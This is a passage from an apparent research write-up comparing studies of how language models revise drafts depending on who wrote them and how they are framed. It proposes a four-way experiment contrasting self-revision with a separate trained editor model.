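The table lists which parts of the two-by-two test each experiment covers.

| Experiment | Who wrote the draft | How the reviser saw it | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui, planted errors | someone else | both ways | corrections nobody asked for |
| Tsui, models' own errors | the reviser | as someone else's | right answers |
| Khullar and colleagues | both | both ways | ratings |
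| Kumaran and colleagues | the reviser | both ways | changes of answer |
| *Cross-Context Review* | the reviser | both ways | errors found |
| *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* | both | not varied | repairs and damage |
| *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* | both | not varied | success after revision |

None of these studies tests actual revisions in all four combinations of model (the upstream model or a separate editor) and draft position (the model's own previous turn or a user's message), and none includes an editor trained for correction, such as Aligner. Researchers could test all four by giving both models the same set of drafts from the upstream model. Each model would see every draft once in each position, followed by the same request to improve it, and the researchers would record repairs and damage for each combination. If the upstream model did as well as the editor when the draft was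 in the user's message, a separate editor would be unnecessary. If the editor did better in both positions, its advantage would come from its parameters.

The editor's parameters differ from the upstream model's because the editor started as a different model and was then trained to correct answers. Testing a third reviser, a copy of the upstream model fine-tuned on the editor's training data, would separate the effects of these two differences. The distinction could matter, since Kumar and colleagues' Pair-SFT training helped a Gemini model repair another model's programs but not its own.
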